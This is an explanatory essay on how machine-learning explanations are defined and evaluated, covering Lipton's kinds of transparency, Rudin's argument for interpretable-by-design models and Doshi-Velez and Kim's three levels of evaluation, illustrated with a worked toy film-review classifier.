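# What "interpretable" means and how machine explanations are evaluated

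## What it means to evaluate a machine explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Its methods produce explanations, such as a marked-up scan for a doctor who receives a model's diagnosis, or the figures that counted against a bank customer's failed loan application. Researchers call a model, or an explanation of one, "interpretable" when it gives people this sort of understanding, and many use the word as a synonym for "explainable". *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people deploying them can interpret the output. Researchers have not settled how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

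### Models, predictions and explanations

In this field, a model is a function that a computer has learned from examples. Its input is a set of features, the facts or measurements that describe one case, and its output is a prediction. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a neural network for critical care that predicts an outcome such as death from features like a patient's age and existing conditions. The output is called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a film review positive or negative, or a language model answers a question.

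A neural network turns input into output by doing a lot of arithmetic with numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted. Anyone with access to the network can print them all. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, remark that such a printout would technically count as an explanation of the whole model, at the lowest possible level of abstraction. Because it would help almost nobody, most definitions refer to the person receiving the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, require much the same of an explanation. When the quality of explanations is in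 dispute, it is safer to define an explanation more loosely, as any output offered to a person as an account of why or how a model produced a result, whether or not the account is true or anybody understands it.

Nauta and colleagues sorted explanations by format into fourteen types. *Unifying VXAI*, a later review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), uses five broader types. Knowing six kinds is enough to follow the arguments about evaluation.

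A heat-map gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the output. In a well-known example that Haufe and colleagues quote, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation scores "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards that prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. On a photograph, the scores appear as colours laid over the pixels, which gives the heat-map its name. A highlight is cruder, since it only marks some words of the input as the ones that mattered. In the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", it might mark only "unfulfilling".

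The flu scores came from a method called LIME, which fits a simpler stand-in model, a short weighted sum, to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. LIME then shows the user the weights, so this case also shows that the kinds of explanation overlap. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such stand-ins to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. A stand-in likewise holds only over some range of inputs, and it can easily mislead a user who does not know that range.

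Another approach is to explain a prediction by showing similar cases. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because it represents the tumour much like certain others. The network turns each case into a list of numbers as it computes its prediction, so software can search the training data for the cases with the closest numbers.

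Language models can also give self-explanations, which are accounts in words of why they gave an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding question that the model Gemma-3-27B got wrong. Given the inputs 10 and 2, a short function called randomNum returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma put the range at 2 to 9. The paper's example of a self-explanation, phrased as if Gemma were replying to a follow-up question, is that it relied on the names of the two parameters, "max" and "min", instead of tracing the arithmetic.

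The last kind of explanation describes a network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations at a given word into a small set of "features" and attaches a short verbal description to each. Features here are components inside the network, not facts about the input. In Karvonen and colleagues' set-up, the user picks a word in a transcript and receives the fifteen most active features at that word, with their descriptions.

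### Why explanations have no answer key

Accuracy is easy to score because the right answers are already written down. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with three sentences from a collection of film reviews that people have labelled positive or negative. Their example model gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive and "we never feel anything for these characters" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and both predictions match the labels. It gives the third sentence, about a handsome but unfulfilling drama, only a 0.18 probability of being negative, so it wrongly classes the sentence as positive. The model therefore gets two out of three right. As Lipton observes, the usual measures of performance can be calculated from just the predictions and the labels, or "ground truth", so they work for every model of this type, whatever goes on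 inside it.

The collection has no second column recording why the model gave the third sentence 0.18. To fill one in, somebody would have to know the reason already. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still have to use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can change from one task or model to the next.

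Experiments help up to a point. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters of randomNum from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma's error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, which is strong evidence that the names mattered. Still, they treat only the measured effect of each edit as ground truth, not the written explanations that come out of such investigations, because many of those are probably partly wrong or leave out other causes. Self-explanations add a further difficulty. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the subject, points out that the same model can give different outputs and different explanations for the same input on different runs.

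A popular substitute is to ask people. In HateXplain, a benchmark for detecting hate speech, annotators mark the part of a text that justifies their decision. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these marks can serve as ground-truth explanations, but that there is no equivalent for explanations written in ordinary language. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the most referenced group of measures, with 119 references, compares explanations with a ready-made answer key, whether human annotations or artificial data. They are rightly wary of using human annotations. The annotators recorded why a person would call the text hateful, so if the model relied on something else, an accurate explanation of the model will disagree with the annotations and score badly.

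Judging an explanation by eye has the same weakness. Suppose a heat-map highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog. The model may be sound and the heat-map accurate, or the model may have used the grass and the explanation method may be faulty. If the heat-map highlights the grass, either the model wrongly relies on the grass and the heat-map correctly shows this, or the model is sound and the method is faulty. Dembinsky and colleagues describe these four combinations and conclude that a person judging by eye is right only when both the model and the method are sound.

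An example from Haufe and colleagues suggests that even when a model's workings are fully visible, the correct explanation can remain unclear. Let Y be the quantity to predict, let X2 be a feature unrelated to Y, and let a second feature be X1 = Y − X2. The best linear model adds the two features together, because X1 + X2 = Y. The model gives X2 the same weight as X1 and could not recover Y without it, yet X2 on its own carries no information about Y, so it is unclear whether X2 should count as important. Something similar could happen in medicine if a disease depended on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use the patient's age to correct the reading, and a doctor who saw "age" near the top of a list of important features might wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age.

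Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate two questions that are combined in this example: which features are responsible for the label in the data, and which features influence the model, even where it relies on an accident of its training data. They construct an answer key for the second question. The approach began with artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts, where the importance of the wings is defined as the drop in the model's output when the wings are removed. They extended this to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

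This is probably the closest anyone has come to having a known correct answer to check explanations against, but it has two limitations. It needs artificial data, because removing a feature from a natural photograph leaves a gap that must be filled, and the resulting image may be unlike anything the model was trained on. It also uses one particular definition of "important", under which a part is important only if removing it changes the prediction. If either of two parts would have been enough for the prediction, removing just one changes nothing, so both are rated unimportant.

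Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that when two heat-map methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed. Every such method assumes what it means for a feature to be absent or which alternative input to compare with, and its scores are meaningful only relative to those assumptions. They want researchers to report the assumptions. Haufe and colleagues go further and want researchers to define the explanation's purpose and the standard of correctness first. They complain that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should pick out, so the method ends up defining the problem it solves. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, notes, however, that there may be several valid explanations for open-ended tasks such as summarising or creative writing.

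In practice, people have often evaluated explanations without a clear standard. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that evaluation largely rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or to not knowing what to do. Dembinsky and colleagues have since counted more than 400 evaluation measures, which they condensed into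 41 groups, but few come with a threshold for what counts as good.

### The film-review example

A toy case makes it easier to see what the various standards demand. The following classifier is an invention, made up for the purpose of trying out each standard on something that a reader can check by hand. It looks for three words in a film review. It adds 3 if "streaming" occurs, adds 1 if "superb" occurs, and subtracts 2 if "dull" occurs. It then turns the sum, s, into a probability that the review is positive:

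probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

The formula converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero gives one half. The classifier outputs "positive" when the result is above one half. Real classifiers can learn rules as odd as the one about "streaming", for instance if the reviews of streaming films in the training data happened to be positive.

The review "A superb film, now streaming" contains two of the three words, so s = 3 + 1 = 4, the probability is 0.982, and the output is "positive". Suppose two methods each explain this output with a highlight. Explanation A marks "superb", and explanation B marks "streaming".

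Most people would find A more sensible than B, because "superb" is praise and "streaming" only tells the reader where to find the film. A is also true, since "superb" did push the sum up. But "streaming" pushed it up three times as far, which is a reason to prefer B. A developer looking for faults would also want B, because it exposes a silly rule, while an editor who just wants to check that the label fits the review may find A more useful. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a similar split between the builders of a system, who ask whether it works as intended, and the people it judges, who may want to know what to do differently next time.

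We know all three of the classifier's weights and every step of the sum, so no further fact about the classifier would settle whether A or B is better. We cannot rank them until someone says what "better" means.

Researchers have proposed several standards for judging models and their explanations. A model is transparent, in Lipton's sense, if a person can understand how it works. The easiest standard to apply to an explanation is whether it does well on a proxy measure, a quantity such as its length that a computer can calculate without human input. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It passes a simulation test if it helps an observer predict the model's outputs better than they could without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' self-explanations pass this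 test. A mechanistic explanation is good if it correctly identifies what the parts inside the network do. An explanation is useful if it improves what someone does with it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the field, recommends this last standard for studies with human users.

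## Lipton's argument that the word covers several properties

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made an early attempt to sort out these standards by examining the word "interpretable." He presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* at a workshop in 2016 and later published a revised version in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton reviewed the literature to see whether they shared an unwritten definition and concluded that they did not, which meant that their claims only looked scientific.

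Lipton's argument is roughly that people want interpretable models for different purposes, and researchers use the word "interpretable" for different properties. A model can have one of these properties and lack another. So we learn very little from someone who only calls a model interpretable, because we don't know which property they mean or whether it serves our purpose.

### Five reasons for wanting interpretability

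An accuracy score requires only predictions and correct labels. If people with an accurate model still ask for an interpretation, they must want something the score doesn't measure. Often nobody knows how to express it as a quantity to maximise. For example, a hiring algorithm should be ethical and legal as well as good at picking productive staff. Lipton found five such aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He doesn't give a test for each, but suitable tests aren't hard to work out, and they have little in common.

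Trust is the vaguest of the five. If trusting a model means expecting it to predict well, a high accuracy score should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, it can be measured by asking people, but their answers may have little to do with how good the model is. Lipton also considers trust as a willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If the model errs only where people would err too, putting it in charge makes results no worse on average. If it errs on cases that people get right, someone should probably keep watching it. Evaluating this kind of trust requires comparing the model's mistakes with human ones case by case.

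Other researchers hope to learn about causes from a model. A simple regression might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects, but an unobserved third factor could produce such an association. Reading the model can suggest a causal hypothesis, but testing it takes an experiment or some other causal study.

Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change, and Lipton's example of a failure comes from a hospital study. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the models learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent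 pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

The usual check, testing the model on patients held back from training, would not have exposed this. The asthmatics among those patients had also gone to intensive care, so a prediction of low risk for them would have looked correct. A proper test would need asthmatics who had not received the extra care. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' treatment just to collect better data, so inspecting the model had to replace that test.

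The team found the rule only because one of their methods produced written rules. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried about patterns they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. They chose logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability, as the film-review classifier does. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it. It was less accurate than the neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random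 patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

Lipton calls a model informative if it gives people something to use in their own decisions. He compares the model to an adviser whose doctoral student asks where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the student can't combine the advice with what she already knows, even if the adviser's judgement is good. A diagnostic model might give a doctor more to work with by showing similar past cases. The natural test is whether the doctor decides better with those cases than with the prediction alone.

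The last aim is fair and ethical decisions. Courts already use predictions of reoffending when they decide whom to detain, and an accuracy figure offers little assurance that the predictions don't discriminate by race. European regulations new at the time suggested that people should be able to get an explanation of an algorithmic decision and contest it. Lipton inferred that a useful explanation would have to rest on claims that could be shown to be false, and that there would have to be a way to change the decision if they were. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model counted four missed payments against her. She can check that claim, and if she missed none, the lender needs a way to correct the record and make a new decision. Lipton noted that little published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions.

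### Three kinds of transparency

After separating the aims, Lipton divides the properties into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanations, which offer other information about it. He distinguishes three forms of transparency, which apply to the whole model, its parts and its training procedure.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The film-review classifier is easily simulatable because its output depends only on which of three words occur, so there are only eight cases to work through. These cases show that every review containing "streaming" comes out positive, even if the only other listed word in it is "dull". This is easy to miss in the weights. Without "streaming", a review comes out positive only if it contains "superb" but not "dull".

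This property has two versions, because a large model can need little computation for any one prediction. Suppose the classifier had a weight for each of 50,000 words. Nobody could take in the whole model, but a review of 100 words would use at most 100 of the weights, so a patient person could still check a single prediction. Lipton's example is the decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million end points, but sorting any one case takes only twenty questions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) describes a similar loan model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It may contain hundreds of grounds for refusal, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applied to her.

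Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks human concentration is limited enough that reasonable people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. No type of model is therefore simulatable by nature. Long rule lists, deep trees and weighted sums with thousands of terms can all be harder to follow than a small neural network. Some researchers now use "simulatability" differently. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it means the degree to which explanations help a person or another model predict a model's outputs. A person might be able to do this without being able to follow any of the model's calculations.

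Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A step in a decision tree might correspond to "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs doesn't meet this requirement, even if its calculation is short. Lipton also warns that weights can seem easier to interpret than they are. For example, the weight that a linear model gives to flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age.

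For example, suppose that vaccination halves everyone's risk of flu, from 20% to 10% for old people and from 4% to 2% for young people. In a group of 100 old and 100 young people, 80 of the old and 20 of the young are vaccinated. The expected number of cases is then 8.4 among the 100 vaccinated people and 7.2 among the 100 unvaccinated. A model fitted to this data without age will give vaccination a positive weight, linking it to a higher risk of flu. Adding age to the model will make the weight negative. Both weights correctly describe an association in the data, but a reader who took the positive one as advice would skip a vaccine that works.

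Whether the film-review classifier is decomposable depends on what counts as an intuitive explanation. Its inputs are ordinary words, and it is easy to see why "superb" adds 1 and "dull" subtracts 2. The classifier is decomposable if we can explain the weight of 3 for "streaming" just by saying that it reflects an association in the training reviews, but not if the weight has to make sense as a reason to think that a reviewer liked the film.

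Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can describe how the error changes as the weights change, and can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. This matters to anyone who plans to retrain a model automatically. Lipton says we have no comparable guarantee for deep learning, which works very well for reasons that researchers don't understand. Rudin notes that when features are correlated, even the simplest form of linear regression can produce very different models that perform equally well, so the contrast is a little less sharp than Lipton makes it.

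The film-review example doesn't settle whether the classifier has algorithmic transparency, because that depends on how its three weights were found. There may be a proof that a standard fitting procedure converges, but there is no such assurance if someone found the weights by trial and error.

People who adopt Lipton's terms don't always keep his meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by his three kinds of transparency, but it counts a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A neural network with all its weights published would arguably pass that test but would fail Lipton's.

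None of these properties helps us choose between explanation A, which highlights "superb", and explanation B, which highlights "streaming". Transparency is a property of the model, and a reader who can do the model's calculation doesn't need either highlight.

### Post-hoc explanations

Human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency, but we still explain our decisions to each other. The process by which we reach a decision may be separate from the one by which we explain it. Lipton suggests that if people are interpretable at all, it is in the sense that they can give such explanations, and that post-hoc explanations of models are similar.

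Lipton describes four kinds of explanation. The first is explanation in words. In one system he cites, a model chooses actions and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, puts the strategy into sentences. These sentences can sound right without describing how the first model chooses. The second kind is visualisation. Researchers gradually altered an image to strengthen the response of chosen parts of an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals. The third kind is local explanation, such as heat-maps and LIME's stand-in models, which describe what the model depends on near one particular input. These explanations may not hold for even slightly different inputs, since changing a single pixel can produce a very different heat-map. The fourth kind is explanation by example. For instance, software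 can retrieve the earlier tumours that a network represents most like the present one.

None of these explanations requires giving up an accurate model, but they can be convincing and false. Lipton compares them to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues like "leadership" when the real reason was often racial or gender discrimination. Developers who adjust an explanation method until users like the results may accidentally produce similarly misleading explanations. In the magazine version of his article, Lipton complains that writers on these methods discuss the form of an explanation but avoid the question of what would make it correct, sometimes by just asking people which explanation they prefer.

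### Linear models against deep networks

To show that the distinctions matter, Lipton applies them to the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. Many people still hold a similar view. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) places linear models among the most interpretable families, along with rule sets and decision trees, and calls deep networks opaque.

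Lipton thinks the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true and uncontroversial if "interpretable" means algorithmically transparent. If it means simulatable, the claim's truth depends on the size of the models. A linear model with three weights is easier to understand as a whole than any deep network, but one with 50,000 weights may be harder to understand than a compact network.

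Lipton argues that deep networks can have the advantage over linear models in decomposability. They usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, such as pixels or a patient's successive measurements. To match their performance, a linear model often needs features that engineers have built by combining and transforming those inputs, and these features may mean nothing to a reader. Lipton and two colleagues had found this with medical records, where linear models came close to a neural network's performance only after such engineering. His verdict seems to me slightly generous to the networks, because his definition of decomposability also covers parameters and calculations. A network that takes blood pressure directly as an input may still have millions of weights that nobody can describe.

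Networks also do better on some kinds of post-hoc explanation. They learn detailed internal representations of their inputs, which researchers can visualise, put into words or use to find similar cases. Linear models have the better record so far for learning about the natural world, but Lipton knows of no theoretical reason for this.

A year later, Lipton (2017) returned to the example in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, where he asks whether a linear model is interpretable. He answers yes if we mean that the model is simple, maybe (with the help of post-hoc methods) if we mean that it can account for its outputs in words, and no if we want it to explain what it depends on in the world. For a human decision-maker, the answers are nearly the opposite. Researchers use the line in the paper's title to justify their work, but Lipton complains that few of them have asked doctors what they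 would accept. Some demands may be impossible to meet. If borrowers want the decision-maker to understand what a loan is, no explanation method will give them that.

Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model transparent should name the kind of transparency and show directly that the model has it. For the film-review classifier, printing the three weights and the formula would establish simulatability. He also asks anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state an objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. The developer who prefers explanation B could say that highlights are meant to expose faulty rules, and then check whether colleagues who see them find more faults.

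### Rudin's case for models that are interpretable by design

Rudin opposes relying on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment. She argues that developers should use models that people can understand in the first place instead of trying to explain black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated to follow or that a company keeps secret.

Her main argument is that explanations "must be wrong". She treats an explanation as a separate model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, we could use the explanation instead of the black box. Since it isn't perfect, it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

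Even close agreement would not show that the two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

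The argument works well against stand-in models but is weaker against explanations that claim less. Explanation B implies only that "streaming" mattered to the output, which is true, and nobody could use it to replace the classifier. Rudin answers that such explanations leave out too much. She shows heat-maps for a photograph of a husky in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". Jacovi and Goldberg reply on different grounds, arguing that a claim to be interpretable by design needs testing as much as any post-hoc explanation does.

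Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why this might be common. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. The pneumonia data fit this account. Caruana and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets using a model that adds up a curve for each feature and terms for a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, a gain equal to most of the neural networks' earlier advantage of about 0.02. Its asthma term was visible, as were suspicious terms for chronic lung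 disease and chest pain that the original project had missed.

More recent evidence is mixed. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared black boxes with an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900. A predictor they built only from the explanations produced by SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, scored 0.895. They take this to lean against Rudin, because a user could keep the more accurate model and still learn nearly everything the interpretable one would have shown. But the results can also be read as supporting Rudin. The black boxes were more accurate because they captured interactions between features, which the explanations left out, so someone who chose a black box for its extra accuracy would get no explanation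 of the interactions that produced it.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that building an interpretable model of equal accuracy takes a lot of specialist knowledge. Rudin accepts this, but thinks that in high-stakes work a flawed model is worse than the extra effort. She proposes banning black boxes for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She limits her claim about accuracy, acknowledging that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, where the right answer is not noisy in the same way. Researchers are now trying to design for interpretability there too, as the title of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) indicates.

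Rudin and Lipton are closer on the meaning of "interpretable" than their conclusions suggest. Rudin holds that the word can never have a single definition, because what counts as interpretable depends on the field. A short list of factors may suit a loan model, but asking for a short list of pixels from an image model makes no sense. A developer who follows her advice therefore still has to say which property the design is meant to have. That property may not be the one users need. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites research in public-policy settings that found interpretable models were not inherently more explainable.

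### Explanation in the philosophy of science

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think that much of the confusion comes from treating "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. Philosophers of science have been refining accounts of explanation since the 1940s, and they see no reason to invent new ones for neural networks. They consider four existing accounts. In the oldest, explaining an event means deducing it from a law and some particular facts. The second replaces the law with a statistical one, which makes the event probable. In the third, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it, and in the fourth, it means describing a mechanism whose parts and activities regularly produce it.

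All four apply to a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. We could deduce why it rated a scan as dense from all its weights, the numbers that encode the scan, and the rule that it chooses the most probable category. This explanation would be extremely long, but a valid deduction remains valid when premises are added. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes a network's explanation harder to understand but never makes the network less explainable.

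They define interpretation as something we do to an explanation to get another that is easier to understand. One way is to cover fewer cases. If a network computes the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|, we can replace this with f(x) = x for positive inputs. Another way is to approximate the network with something more familiar, such as a small decision tree. The first method works for the film-review classifier. A full explanation of why it classified "A superb film, now streaming" as positive would give the weights and the sum. We could replace that with the statement that it classifies every review containing "streaming" as positive, which is shorter and still true but doesn't cover any other reviews.

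One objection is that a list of millions of weights explains nothing if nobody can understand it. Some philosophers hold that an explanation has to suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding something requires an explanation of it plus a further condition that depends on the person, so a lack of understanding doesn't show that there is no explanation. Students, for example, can often give an explanation before they understand it.

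This gives "interpretable" one meaning where Lipton found several, and is a reply to Krishnan, a philosopher who considers the search for a definition misguided. It does not supply a test, so evaluators still have to choose what to measure and on whom. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that we can't judge whether an interpretation has succeeded until we decide which features of an explanation produce understanding, and that these features may differ for an engineer, a radiologist and a patient.

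## Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation

Lipton wanted researchers to say which property they meant and to show that a model had it, but he didn't explain how to test for it. A year later, the machine-learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a general scheme for such tests. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Most of this definition came from a dictionary, but they added the words "to a human".

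Whether a model's terms are understandable depends on who is reading, so it can't be measured without consulting people, as the number of weights can. "Diastolic blood pressure" is clear to a nurse but may mean nothing to her patient. A claim that a model is interpretable is therefore partly a claim about people, and someone eventually has to test it on them. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that they had no formal definition of an explanation, but hoped that experiments would eventually supply working definitions.

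### When an explanation is needed

Doshi-Velez and Kim think that some systems don't need to explain their decisions, such as ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. An explanation is unnecessary if bad results have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance must belong in the second group. But people can be wrong about whether they have tested a system enough, as the pneumonia networks showed.

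In other cases, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue, we need explanations because the problem formulation is incomplete: someone wants something from the system that they can't fully specify as a quantity to optimise or a list of tests to pass. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can put a number on that uncertainty and reason with it. When part of the problem is missing from the formulation, the size of the resulting error is unknown.

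The pneumonia case, which isn't one of their examples, illustrates the difference. More records of asthmatic patients would have made the estimate of their death rate more precise, but the estimate would still have been for patients who got intensive care, which is the wrong quantity for deciding whom to send home.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this kind:

- **Scientific understanding.** Scientists want knowledge, and nobody can state completely what knowledge is, so they ask for explanations that they can turn into it.
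- **Safety.** Nobody can list all the circumstances in which a complex system might fail.
- **Ethics.** A lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to program. There may also be biases that nobody thought to rule out.
- **Mismatched objectives.** A clinical system may be very good at choosing treatments to control cholesterol while ignoring whether patients will stick to them.
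- **Trade-offs.** Privacy and accuracy may each be well defined, but if nobody knows exactly how one affects the other, people may have to decide case by case.

On this view, interpretability is mostly a means of checking for something else. If we could write down exactly what fairness requires, we could test a model for it directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that fairness and privacy researchers have formalised some of their criteria and made rapid progress without needing interpretability. Where there is no formal criterion, an explanation can help people see the effects of that gap.

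### From real tasks to proxy measures

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

In **application-grounded** evaluation, experts do the job that the explanation is meant to help with. If a model is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the experimenters measure results such as whether the doctors catch more errors. For a system that gives homework hints, they measure whether students do better afterwards. Researchers can use a shorter or partial version of the task to attract more experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend measuring how much explanations written by people help others with the same task, as a baseline. These experiments take a lot of time and careful design, but success is strong evidence that the system works because they test it on the job it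 was built for.

**Human-grounded** evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, which makes the experiments cheaper and allows more participants. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Since there is no real job to measure, the experimenters need some other sign that an explanation is good, ideally one that doesn't depend on whether the model's prediction was right. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs:

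- In a **forced choice**, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In **forward simulation**, they get an explanation and an input, and have to work out the model's output.
- In **counterfactual simulation**, they get an explanation, an input and an output, and have to say what would need to change for the model to give a different output.

We can try these tasks on the review "A superb film, now streaming". In a forced choice, most people would probably prefer explanation A, which marks "superb", though this may only show that A is more plausible. In forward simulation, the highlight in either explanation would lead people to answer "positive", so the experimenters would need other reviews to tell A and B apart.

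To test counterfactual simulation, suppose we ask people how to make the output negative. Someone who has seen A will probably delete "superb", which leaves a sum of 3. Someone who has seen B will probably delete "streaming", which leaves a sum of 1. Both outputs are still positive. Deleting both words would work, as would deleting "streaming" and adding "dull". Both highlights are true, but neither gives people enough information to find a correct answer.

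**Functionally-grounded** evaluation uses a proxy measure, such as the number of features in a model or the depth of a decision tree, instead of testing with people. This is attractive because even simple experiments on people cost money and need ethical approval, which a machine-learning researcher may not be able to manage.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxy measures most appropriate once experiments on people have validated them. If someone has shown that people can follow decision trees of a certain size, another researcher can reasonably claim progress by making trees of that size more accurate. Using fewer features than a rival method is an achievement only if someone has shown that fewer features make a model easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept unvalidated proxies when a method is too immature to test on people or when testing would be unethical. In those cases,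 a good score is only provisional evidence, because nobody has checked that the measure tracks understanding.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose that, at every level, the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims that an explanation helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. One who claims only to have found a better way of making models sparse can report sparsity. Researchers can therefore skip experiments on people if they limit their claims accordingly.

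### The task-by-method matrix

To use proxies properly, researchers need to know which ones predict success in which applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell shows how well the method worked for that task. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30.

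Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest analysing the matrix by factorisation, a technique also used for recommending products. A computer assigns a short list of numbers to each task and each method. It predicts a cell by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It chooses the lists so that these predictions fit the known cells as well as possible.

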